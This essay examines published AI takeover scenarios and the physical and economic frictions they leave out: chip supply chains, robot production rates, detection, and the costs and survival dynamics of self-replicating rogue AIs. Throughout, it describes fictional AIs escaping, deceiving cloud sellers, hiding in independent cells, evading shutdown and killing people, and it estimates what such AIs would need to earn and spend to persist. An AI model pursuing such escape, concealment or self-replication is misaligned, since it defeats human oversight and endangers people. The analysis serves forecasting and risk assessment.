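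METR's result is therefore good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but we cannot judge from it whether *AI 2027* is right about the much larger speedups that come later. The measurements come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

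Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This supports the idea that AI researchers can get more out of the machines they have. It does not contradict *AI 2027*, where the shortage of GPUs for experiments becomes severe only after AI has taken over nearly all the research.

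Earlier estimates of how much AI helps programmers varied widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of four times. METR had measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and warned that people find it hard to judge their own speedup.

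Forecasts depend heavily on the starting figure. In the AI Futures Project's simplest model, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding requires a 20-fold speedup. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. It would take 13 months starting from the employees' fourfold speedup and 44 months starting from a 1.04-fold speedup.

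#### The forecasters' own revisions

Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events of *AI 2027*, but they never all expected the events to happen that year, and their median forecasts were later. Coauthor Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that could take over coding a year and a half later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his own median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited faster progress by coding agents. In a delayed second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that real events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace.

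In that update, the forecasters also graded some individual predictions. In the story, China nationalizes its AI research and directs most of its new chips to one site in mid-2026, which the forecasters say does not seem to have happened. This matters beyond the missed date because a state that commits its resources to one AI project is an important source of compute in both of their scenarios.

Two changes to the forecasting model add friction. The forecasters now include the time it takes to train a new model before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely. One forecaster also assumes, in a quarter of the model's runs, that going from automated coding to expert-level AI takes at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that researchers must do in sequence.

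Their forecasts still leave out government control. According to the second-quarter update, the dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no intervention to slow it down. In both of their scenarios, however, officials help decide whether Agent-4 keeps its machines.

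## From computing power to factories, chips and energy

An AI that controls every GPU in the world still depends on the people who keep them running. Technicians replace broken parts, power companies supply electricity, and factories make new chips. If the AI killed these people before it could do their jobs, its hardware would soon stop working. If an AI wanted to overpower humanity without wiping it out, people could still retake a data center that had no guards, weapons or power supply of its own.

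At some point, the AI has to turn compute into control of physical production. This step involves some of the longest delays in its resource growth, because building a factory takes months or years, compared with minutes to copy a program.

### What one GPU depends on

Nvidia designs the H100, but TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan and joins it to memory chips from other firms. TSMC draws the finest patterns on the silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. ASML buys the mirrors for them from Zeiss in Germany. The supply chain also includes quartz miners, refiners who turn the quartz into very pure silicon, and suppliers of special gases and chemicals. If TSMC stopped work, no other company could replace it quickly, and TSMC's lithography machines would not keep running for long without parts and engineers from ASML.

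An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. In Clymer's story, an AI called U3 gathers the equivalent of 10,000 H100s outside the company that built it. Running them around the clock would take up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and someone would have to fuel and repair the power plants.

Making more chips also takes more factories. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chip, took about two years and eight months. An AI could speed up construction by working day and night, but it would still need ASML's machines and people who know how to run them.

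### Yudkowsky's molecular machines

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) describes an AI that needs almost none of this. It learns to design proteins for particular jobs, has existing laboratories make them, and finds one person to do the remaining work by hand. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things from individual atoms.

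Such machines would replace the whole supply chain. Their parts would be atoms, which are available everywhere and don't need a factory to make them precise. The machines could also copy themselves, and they would work fast because they are very small. Only the laboratories and the AI's one helper could refuse the AI.

Yudkowsky imagines this might take about a week once the AI can design the proteins. He allows for laboratory work and courier delivery, but leaves almost no time for anything to go wrong. If each order took three days and the AI needed 20 rounds of testing, it would wait 60 days. With 200 rounds, it would wait about 20 months. Thinking a million times faster than a person would help it plan each round but would not speed up delivery. Clymer takes this delay more seriously. In his scenario, the AI also does laboratory biology, and experiments that last days are its biggest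 bottleneck, even though it runs many tests in simulation.

Part of Yudkowsky's starting condition has been met since 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold began accurately predicting the shapes of many natural proteins. But nobody has built a machine like the one he describes, and designing new proteins that work together is much harder than predicting the shape of an existing one. Umbrello and Baum (2018) write in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that manufacturing with atomic precision does not exist and may not be feasible. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves from common ingredients, but no cell makes GPUs or power plants.

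Yudkowsky offers the route only as one he thought of himself, and expects a much smarter AI to find a better one. He also recommends that people designing safe AI assume it will have extreme power, since a design that is dangerous under that assumption has a flaw. That advice doesn't depend on whether the one-week timeline is realistic, but a forecast of a takeover within a week does.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

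In *AI 2027*, people build the factories willingly. In 2028, the AIs convince the American and Chinese governments that each needs new weapons to keep up with the other. Both countries set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the usual permits do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and an AI called Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

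Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimate that this economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and that it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy. They point out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The AI waits until mid-2030, when it no longer needs human workers, to kill nearly everyone.

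The best check on these numbers is Denain and Rivière's (2026) report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, which estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
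| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and the world already makes more than that if drones and robot vacuum cleaners count. *AI 2027* describes the robots only as a variety of types, but they have to replace factory workers, so humanoids are the closest comparison.

On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect makers to produce about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Raising output to 12 million a year by the end of 2028 would require 60-fold growth in one year. In the fastest wartime expansion they list, American synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War. At that rate, robot makers would not reach 12 million a year until mid-2030.

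They also estimate that if demand for robots became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, makers could clearly produce 1.5–3 million humanoids a year three years later, and plausibly 5–10 million. Building a new robot factory takes 6–9 months in China if everyone hurries, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Precision gearboxes are scarcer than factory space. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and present output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry bought gearboxes.

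Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gets a far larger number by comparing weights. Car makers produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If they could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make over 800 million robots a year, and *AI 2027*'s 12 million would take less than 2% of their capacity. The comparison shows that the world has plenty of metal and assembly lines, but car plants cannot make the gearboxes that robots need.

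Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, and leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligence could design a robot that needs fewer precision parts. *AI 2027* may therefore be right that production could grow faster than in any war, but it gives no reason to expect more than ten times as much growth in the first year.

The later part of the story requires even faster growth. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. If production started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the zones would make about 32 million robots between the end of 2028 and mid-2030, fewer than the number of cars the world makes in a year. With a doubling time of two months, they would make 1.5 billion. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think a robot economy might eventually double in weeks, like some plants and insects,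 but their one-year doubling time is too slow to produce the ending they describe.

They also do not say when the zones make their first chips. The zones exist for about two years before the AI kills its human workers, and even the Kumamoto plant took longer than that to build.

#### Robots that build robots

The most detailed argument for such fast growth is *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for the organization Forethought. They expect production to grow in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They think this could raise output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would become three times as productive, and people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology.

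Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for robots in two ways, one of which uses figures from American manufacturing. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

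The second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the normal pace might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. An economy that doubles that quickly must also build new factories fast, which raises the doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI labor lowers it to about one year.

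Their main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but in an appendix they conclude that it is probably "a few years". They expect robots to get cheaper as production grows, so that the growth rate itself doubles after every one to five doublings. If it doubles after every three, a 512-fold increase takes a little over five years with an initial doubling time of one year, and nearly 16 years with an initial doubling time of three.

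In an online discussion of the note, a commenter argued that robots cannot build factories without raw materials, and that new mines take years to plan and build. One of the two researchers replied that a three-year delay does not stop the economy from doubling every year, because the robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. This is correct as long as they start early enough. If mines make up 5% of all equipment, adding seven times the present number would take as much work as building 35% of the present stock of equipment. Spread over three years, a fast-growing robot economy could manage that.

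Chip factories would be harder. If a factory takes three and a half years to build and the economy doubles every year, its builders must plan for an economy 11 times larger than when they started. The robots would also have to expand ASML and its suppliers in advance.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, still expects very fast growth. In its later scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends a slower path, governments strictly limit robot production, but world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, doubling every 16 months.

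### Clymer's hidden bases

In Clymer's scenario, U3 cannot wait for people to build an economy for it, because rival AIs are catching up. It builds bases on every major continent, hides them from satellites under large canopies, and stocks them with batteries, AI hardware, excavators, concrete mixers, machine tools and military equipment. It then starts a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases. Recruits from criminal groups and cults, whom U3 has protected from infection, work in the bases under constant surveillance.

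By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive. U3's soldiers collect survivors, and U3 directs the recovery of industry. It is building nuclear power plants by 2029, and robots outnumber human laborers by 2031.

A reader commented under the story that 3% of humanity could not maintain the industry U3 needs. Three percent is about 240 million people, more than some estimates of how many workers AI depends on today. But the survivors are hungry and scattered, and many of the people who knew how to run a power plant or a chip factory are dead. Even with instructions from U3, the survivors would lack spare parts that nobody makes anymore.

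The robots are also hard to account for. In Clymer's scenario, people outnumber robots by a million to one in mid-2026, which means there are about 8,000 robots. If one survivor in ten works for U3, it needs more than 24 million robots by 2031. By Denain and Rivière's central estimate, an intact world economy would take over three years of all-out effort to make that many. U3 starts with a ruined economy, though U3 is far more capable than the engineers they have in mind.

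Clymer does not explain how U3 makes new chips, but U3 could run for years on the ones it has. If a tenth of its GPUs failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity is a more urgent problem, because U3 runs mostly in its company's data centers and Clymer does not say who keeps them powered and cooled once the workers are sick or hiding. If they shut down, U3 would have to rebuild with only the hardware in its bases.

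| Route | Delays included | Delays left out |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines | Laboratory work and delivery, about a week in total | Failed experiments and repeated orders |
| Robot economy | Converting factories, about a year per doubling, and two years before the attack | Shortages of parts, new mines and chip factories |
| Hidden bases | Experiments that last days, months of preparation, and about four years of rebuilding | Repairs, loss of grid power, training workers and making new chips |

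### When AI could do without people

Clymer has robots outnumber human laborers about four years after the collapse. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robots, debate how long this shift would take in the real world. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI that could maintain itself and keep increasing its population if every human died. It would need to run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots.

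Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance it will never happen.

They disagree first about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would quickly make them useful. Clymer makes the same assumption in his story. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, especially the hands, which must sense touch and apply exactly the right force. These views may be closer than they seem, because software cannot learn to use a robot's hands well without data on touch and movement. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), collecting such data is slow and expensive, which is a significant bottleneck. Lee also concedes that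 many cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them.

He worries more about repairs. A human body works for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, 100 million would eventually be at work. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, only about 190,000 would be at work at any time. Forecasts of robot production are therefore not enough to settle the disagreement.

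Lee argues that machines in the physical world usually spread slowly. In about 2020 he saw Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed to work well, and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not common. Once a humanoid robot as capable as a person exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more. Neither example involves a superintelligent designer or unlimited money, so they are stronger evidence against rapid expansion in the next few years than against rapid expansion over Cotra's whole decade.

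#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee then asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have knowledge about particular machines that isn't in any book.

Cotra answers that companies may train AI on that knowledge because it would be profitable, or that AI may become good enough at learning to acquire it by trial and error. Training by companies would help an AI that waited, like Agent-5. U3 attacks before companies have had time to automate these jobs, so it would have to rely on trial and error.

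Lee and Cotra also disagree about how profitable automation would be. Lee doubts that automating a chip factory would make it run much faster, so the owner would save little more than the workers' salaries. Cotra replies that TSMC cannot build factories fast enough to meet demand for AI chips. If a shortage of trained people holds back new factories, automation would be worth far more than the salaries it saves. This argument is weaker for the thousands of smaller suppliers further up the chain, where no single job is valuable enough to justify its own AI system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs.

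#### How many people an AI would need

Whether an AI is fully self-sufficient may matter less than how many people it still needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might get by with volunteers and people it had coerced. She imagines them wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions, much as the workers do in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story.

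Lee thinks this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would need tens of millions of people. Even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the rest, and the same goes for many other sites. An AI could reduce that number by dropping most of the products people want and making only what its own hardware needs, but nobody has worked out how many products that would include.

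Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made, and whether general-purpose robots keep improving. She also wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count the people at each stage. Lee would look at how much humanoids cost and how easy they are to repair. He focuses on humanoids because he expects specialized robots to automate 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person.

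Production of humanoid robots is already doubling every six months, which seems to support Cotra's view. But Denain and Rivière caution that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is weak evidence that the robots can replace workers.

### Living off what is left

In an online discussion of Byrnes's "Foom & Doom", a commenter argued that much of the disagreement about AI takeover is about logistics. Many people who expect a quick takeover assume, often without saying so, that a superintelligence can make supply chains trivial. Nanotechnology would do this, but the commenter expected developing it to take at least a year of real experiments. Without nanotechnology, an AI that destroyed civilization would also destroy the trade that supplied its own power and parts.

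Byrnes replied that an AI could start with very little. He imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one human-level AI on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots it could control remotely. The robots would collect chips and panels from houses and data centers, and build more robots from scrap. Each additional chip could run another copy of the AI.

The commenter objected that the electricity grid would fail within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had chosen solar panels for this reason, and the commenter then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

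The power supply in this example is realistic. A household panel rated at 400 watts might average 80 watts over day and night in a sunny place, so nine panels and a battery could run one H100. The robots are a bigger assumption, since nobody has shown that two of today's robots could repair each other, let alone build a third. Byrnes also assumes that the AI can think well on a single chip. If it needed 100 H100s, as one copy of Sable does, it would have to collect and connect 900 panels before it could think.

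Byrnes argues that making new chips would be easier than it looks from today's supply chain, which companies have built to make chips cheaply. An AI with no competitors could use simpler methods, such as drawing patterns with beams of electrons instead of extreme ultraviolet light. Electron-beam machines are much easier to build but very slow, so the AI would need millions of them in enormous warehouses. That might take decades, but the delay would hardly matter to an AI with no humans left to oppose it.

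## Detection and human resistance

An AI that gathers resources while people can still oppose it risks exposure. Other frictions limit further gains, but exposure can also take away what the AI already has. If a cloud company discovers that an AI is renting its machines, the AI can lose the machines, the accounts and the money in them on the same day.

An AI's risk of detection rises as it grows because each additional account, payment or helper could make somebody suspicious. Suppose each rental account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompting an investigation. An AI with ten accounts has a 1% chance of prompting at least one investigation, while an AI with 1,000 accounts has a 63% chance.

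An AI could limit the damage by dividing itself into cells that share no accounts or machines, so that investigators who find one cell do not find the rest. But each cell needs enough hardware to run the model. Sable's 2,000 GPUs can hold only 20 complete copies, so Sable could form at most 20 cells. Since every cell would run the same model and probably behave similarly, one good clue might still lead investigators to all of them.

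Discovery also makes the other frictions worse. Once people learn that an AI has rented computers under a false name, sellers have a reason to check all their customers more carefully, so one careless AI can make renting harder for every other AI.

### Stories in which people notice the escape

Nobody notices the AI's escape in Branwen's and Clymer's stories, but people notice at once in the short story *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*. Google DeepMind's most advanced AI breaks out, and on December 26 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announces that DeepMind will concentrate on disabling it. The AI, which calls itself ALICE, runs scams, makes threats and attacks public infrastructure. People riot, and some begin to worship ALICE. At New Year, it calls the US president to make a deal, possibly because it needs more compute, money and influence.

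People also notice the AIs in *AI and Leviathan*, but these AIs are much weaker. Several spread over the internet as intelligent malware, which reminds security experts of the Morris worm, which disrupted the early internet in 1988. Governments rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications, websites make users prove that they are human, and the internet begins to break up. AI with general human-level ability arrives around 2029, but shortages of data and compute delay superintelligence.

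| AI | Do people notice the escape? | Pace of the rest of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy | No | Wipes out humanity within a month |
| U3 | No | Attacks in June 2026 and wins by the end of the year |
| Sable | No | Makes its breakthrough three years after it emerged |
| ALICE | Yes | Makes demands of the president within a week |
| The AIs in *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Society adapts over several years |

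An AI that nobody has noticed can choose its own pace. Sable and U3 use the time to prepare, and Clippy hurries only because it cannot be sure that its escape went unnoticed. ALICE cannot quietly save up for more GPUs while DeepMind is hunting it, so it demands resources openly, which lets it skip most of the compounding resource growth.

The AIs in *AI and Leviathan* are too weak to take over anyway, and the shortages of data and compute would delay superintelligence even if nobody had noticed the malware. *AI and Leviathan* therefore doesn't show that detection slows a takeover by years. ALICE's story suggests that early detection might do little against a much stronger AI.

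In Branwen's scenario, human resistance comes too late. When governments try to lock down the internet, the lawful companies obey, which causes an instant global recession. Most of the other networks keep running over cables, satellites and radio links that nobody has managed to block, and some of the countries under quarantine treat the quarantine as an act of war. Resistance is more effective in the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, which assumes that the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, Agent-4 has to settle for a deal, partly because governments are searching data centers for it.

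### A world with a million rogue AIs

Resistance plays a much larger part in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) by Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures. The scenario branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, and its rogue AIs are numerous, fairly weak and known to everyone.

The first AI that can copy itself over the cloud without human help appears in early 2026. About six months later, somebody releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. Some people run it without proper safeguards. Others deliberately send it out to copy itself, usually with some cryptocurrency to get started.

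Most of these AIs have instructions to make money, legally or otherwise. They spend most of their income on more compute and send some to the people who deployed them. These payments slow the AIs' growth, as any other loss would, but their numbers still increase exponentially for several months before governments can organize a response.

Governments cannot eliminate all the rogue AIs without shutting down most data centers, which would do too much economic damage. They set up teams to hunt the most harmful ones, with help from AI companies such as OpenBrain, and start building systems to monitor who is using compute. By November 2026, about 100,000 running copies are at large.

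| Goal | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Making money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

The destructive group is small because the hunters concentrate on it, but AIs from the other groups keep joining it, so it never disappears. An AI that quietly earns money is much more likely to survive. Governments also undermine their own efforts by paying for most of the cyberwarfare agents.

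None of these AIs can use its income to become superintelligent. They can fine-tune themselves and improve the software around the model, but they have too little compute to do more. Experts reassure the public of this after a brief panic.

In February 2027, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, and the US government responds by letting copies of Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Some of the copies rent machines from cloud companies. One company notices several accounts buying large amounts of compute with cryptocurrency and realizes that the customer may be a very capable AI. The authorities would probably confiscate the model without paying for it, so instead of reporting it, the company or one of its employees copies Agent-2 and sells access on the dark web. Other people persuade some of the agents to hand over copies. Within a month, anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2,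 and it soon replaces most of the older rogue AIs.

Many countries then make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities much more thoroughly. The companies that sell compute to rogue AIs object strongly, because they would lose a lot of business. Some countries don't restrict the AIs at all, because they want the extra labor. Many AIs get past the new checks, often with human help.

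By April 2027 there are about 1 million rogue instances. Several hundred thousand of them and a few million people support a campaign for AI rights, while some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people. The constant crises, and later the threat from Agent-4, lead the United States and China to cooperate earlier than in *AI 2027*. The story ends with two balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system under a treaty overseen by superintelligent AIs.

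The episode with the cloud company is the most useful part of this story for thinking about friction, because it shows that a chokepoint stops an AI only if whoever controls it wants to refuse. Clippy has to deceive the sales staff, but Agent-2 keeps spreading after its supplier has worked out what it is. The supplier alone would bear the losses from reporting Agent-2, while most of the harm from staying silent would fall on other people.

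### What the count assumes

Ånestrand initially expected rogue AIs to have larger effects, but he concluded that a model like Agent-2 is too big for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances. By November 2026, his rogue AIs have not reached "saturation", his term for the level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. He also expects them to trail the best AIs by a few months, because models that anyone can download are that far behind.

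The count also depends on the assumptions that somebody releases a capable enough model by mid-2026, people supply the first AIs with money, the AIs earn more than they cost to run, and they copy themselves faster than the authorities shut them down.

Growth from 100,000 to 1 million in five months is an increase of 58% a month, or a doubling about every 45 days. The AIs must have spread much faster at first. If 100 of them were loose at the start of July, they would have had to double every 12 days to reach 100,000 by the start of November.

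Ånestrand describes Agent-2 only as very large, but a calculation from a 2024 online debate about rogue AIs suggests what such a model might cost to run. A participant considered a model of about ten terabytes split across 20 servers, each with eight H100s, linked by an ordinary data center connection. The 160 GPUs might produce 15,000 tokens per second, enough for 300 instances that each write 50 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the servers would cost $320 an hour, or $1.07 per instance.

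At that rate, 1 million instances need about 530,000 H100s. If 1% of the 48 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 were available to rent, they could run 900,000 instances, and 5% could run 4.5 million. Ånestrand's limit of a few million is therefore reasonable, at least for AIs that rent their hardware.

The AIs' income is harder to explain. If the authorities shut down a fifth of the rogue AIs each month, the survivors must nearly double for the population to still grow by 58%. Each survivor then has to pay for itself and one new copy, which means earning about $2.13 an hour, close to what the median Mechanical Turk worker earned. But a million AIs earning this much would take in $51 million a day, 75 times the highest estimate of what all Mechanical Turk workers together earned in a day. The AIs would have to spread across many markets, steal a lot, or keep receiving money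 from people. In the story they do some of each, and states help pay for the cyberwarfare agents, which make up a quarter of the population by early 2027.

A lone copy of such a large model would have to rent all 160 GPUs, at $7,680 a day, before it had earned anything, rather than half a GPU at $1.07 an hour. This makes the starting money from human owners more important than it first appears. Without a sponsor, a rogue AI would probably have to begin as a smaller, less capable model.

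### The public record in December 2026

November 2026 has passed, and there is no public evidence of anything close to 100,000 rogue AIs. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken out of containment and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near. At the end of that month, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI was coming soon, which implies it had not yet arrived.

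AI agents left test environments and got into other companies' systems in 2026, and the European Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over this as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). An AI that has not fully escaped is still easy to stop. According to a reporter's notes on a visit to Washington by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the company's "rogue model has been deactivated permanently". A developer could not permanently deactivate a model with copies on other people's servers.

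The public sometimes learns of such events months later. In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described an incident from May. A few rogue AIs could therefore be running without the public knowing. But in Ånestrand's story, rogue AIs have caused a public panic by November and governments have teams hunting them, which nobody could have missed.

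One likely reason for the delay is cost. *the next ecology*, a 2026 online essay, describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as capable enough to become a threat if it could afford to run itself. The essay estimates that a frontier model needs a GPU cluster worth about a million dollars. It predicts self-replicating models by the end of 2027, which would be about a year and a half later than in Ånestrand's timeline.

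An AI that rents its hardware needs less money to start. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour, so an AI small enough to fit on them could start with a few hundred dollars. It would then have to earn $140,000 a year to keep running.

An AI agent that emailed the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2026 had made no money in its first 12 days. The agent ran on a platform called iLands, and somebody posted its email in an online discussion. By then the agent had written three articles and received 22 likes from people. It had 5,163 of the platform's tokens left and was using about 168 a day, so it would run out in 31 days. The agent was not rogue, and one agent writing articles is weak evidence of what a better model could earn. But people had given it a place to run and a starting balance, as they do for most of Ånestrand's AIs, and it still had no income to reinvest.

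### Survival and growth

The 2024 debate was mainly about how much rogue AIs would matter if they appeared. The opening post warned that once an AI could support itself, adapt and avoid shutdown, people might never get rid of it. Anyone with a copy of the model could restart it, and nobody could turn off the internet for long because food deliveries to cities depend on it. The post predicted that the number of rogue AIs would level off, but that competition among them would favor the ones best at surviving and gaining power. It put the chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%.

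A critic found this much less worrying. Rogue AIs would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading the people trying to stop them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large amounts of money, they would have to fool the police as well. Meanwhile, people would be giving sensitive work, including AI research, to millions of other AIs that might also have bad goals. The critic made an exception for superintelligence, which could overcome all these difficulties.

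Both can be right, because a population of rogue AIs can be very hard to eliminate and still stay small. Suppose that each AI makes *c* copies of itself a month while hardware is plentiful, that people shut down a share *s* of the population each month, and that there is hardware for at most *K* instances. Copying slows as the hardware fills up, until the new copies only replace the ones that people shut down. The population then settles at

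*K*(1 − *s*/*c*).

Suppose the available hardware has room for 3 million AI instances, each instance makes one copy of itself per month, and people shut down half the population each month. Under these conditions, 1.5 million instances remain. If stricter identity checks cut the hardware to 100,000 places, 50,000 remain, a reduction of 97%. To eliminate the population, people would have to shut AIs down at least as fast as the AIs could copy themselves with plenty of room, and the last few would be the hardest to find.

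One participant in the debate thought that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might survive even a determined worldwide effort to remove them, much as insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived by working in separate cells. But the participant also thought the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and did not claim that they could get even 5% of it.

Another person in the debate had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. This is good evidence that a small operation could find hardware in 2024, but much weaker evidence that a large one could, since reaching 480,000 GPUs would take 20,000 such rentals.

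People would also try harder to stop an AI that caused more trouble. In a 2026 online discussion, a commenter predicted that a self-replicating agent would be on the internet by the end of the year, that nobody would be able to remove it, and that it would hardly affect anyone's daily life. Another replied that people might well ignore an AI that wrote blog posts or ran small scams, but would hunt down one that did visible damage, and would probably succeed. In the formula, *s* would then rise with the size of the operation, so an AI could survive for years by staying small but could not take over the world that way.

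Rogue AIs whose computing stock stopped growing would also fall behind. Suppose they hold 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the stock projected for the end of 2026. By the earlier estimate, they could run 450,000 instances. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year and theirs stays the same, their share drops below 0.02% in three years. Even if they all worked together, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them about 19 months, assuming a sixfold loss from using scattered machines, and lawful developers would have much better models by then.

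A defender of the opening post objected that an AI good at hacking might seize more than 90% of the internet and end up with more compute than the AI companies. But most internet devices are of little use for training, and five large companies own most of the world's AI compute. An AI that could seize and hold those companies' data centers would already have overcome most of the resistance that matters.

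Rogue AIs would have better prospects if lawful developers stopped or slowed down. Another participant in the debate guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The critic replied that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to restrict the rogue AIs' compute. The other participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought cutting off every rogue AI might be considerably harder than slowing down companies, which have human employees and are easier to track. A long pause would also make slow training worthwhile. During a three-year pause, rogue AIs with 240,000 GPUs could finish their 19-month training run and use the result for the remaining 17 months.

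## Whether the omissions matter

Every takeover story leaves out some friction, because nobody can describe everything that would happen. An omission weakens the story only if the missing friction could have changed the ending. How much it weakens the story also depends on what its author wants to prove.

Some omissions are deliberate. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures for AI. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can use the futures to test their own policies.

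Takeover stories also differ in purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable as an illustration. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their book's website, they write that every detail in a story about the future is a chance for the story to be wrong, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Kokotajlo and his coauthors offered *AI 2027* as a forecast, so errors in its dates and quantities matter more.

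An author can ignore most losses and delays when showing only that a takeover is possible, because one route without an impossible step is enough. The author has to include them to show that a takeover is likely, or likely by a certain year.

### Multiplying the steps

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls the forecast "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that it needs eight things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. He treats them as independent and multiplies the chances to get about 4 in 100 billion.

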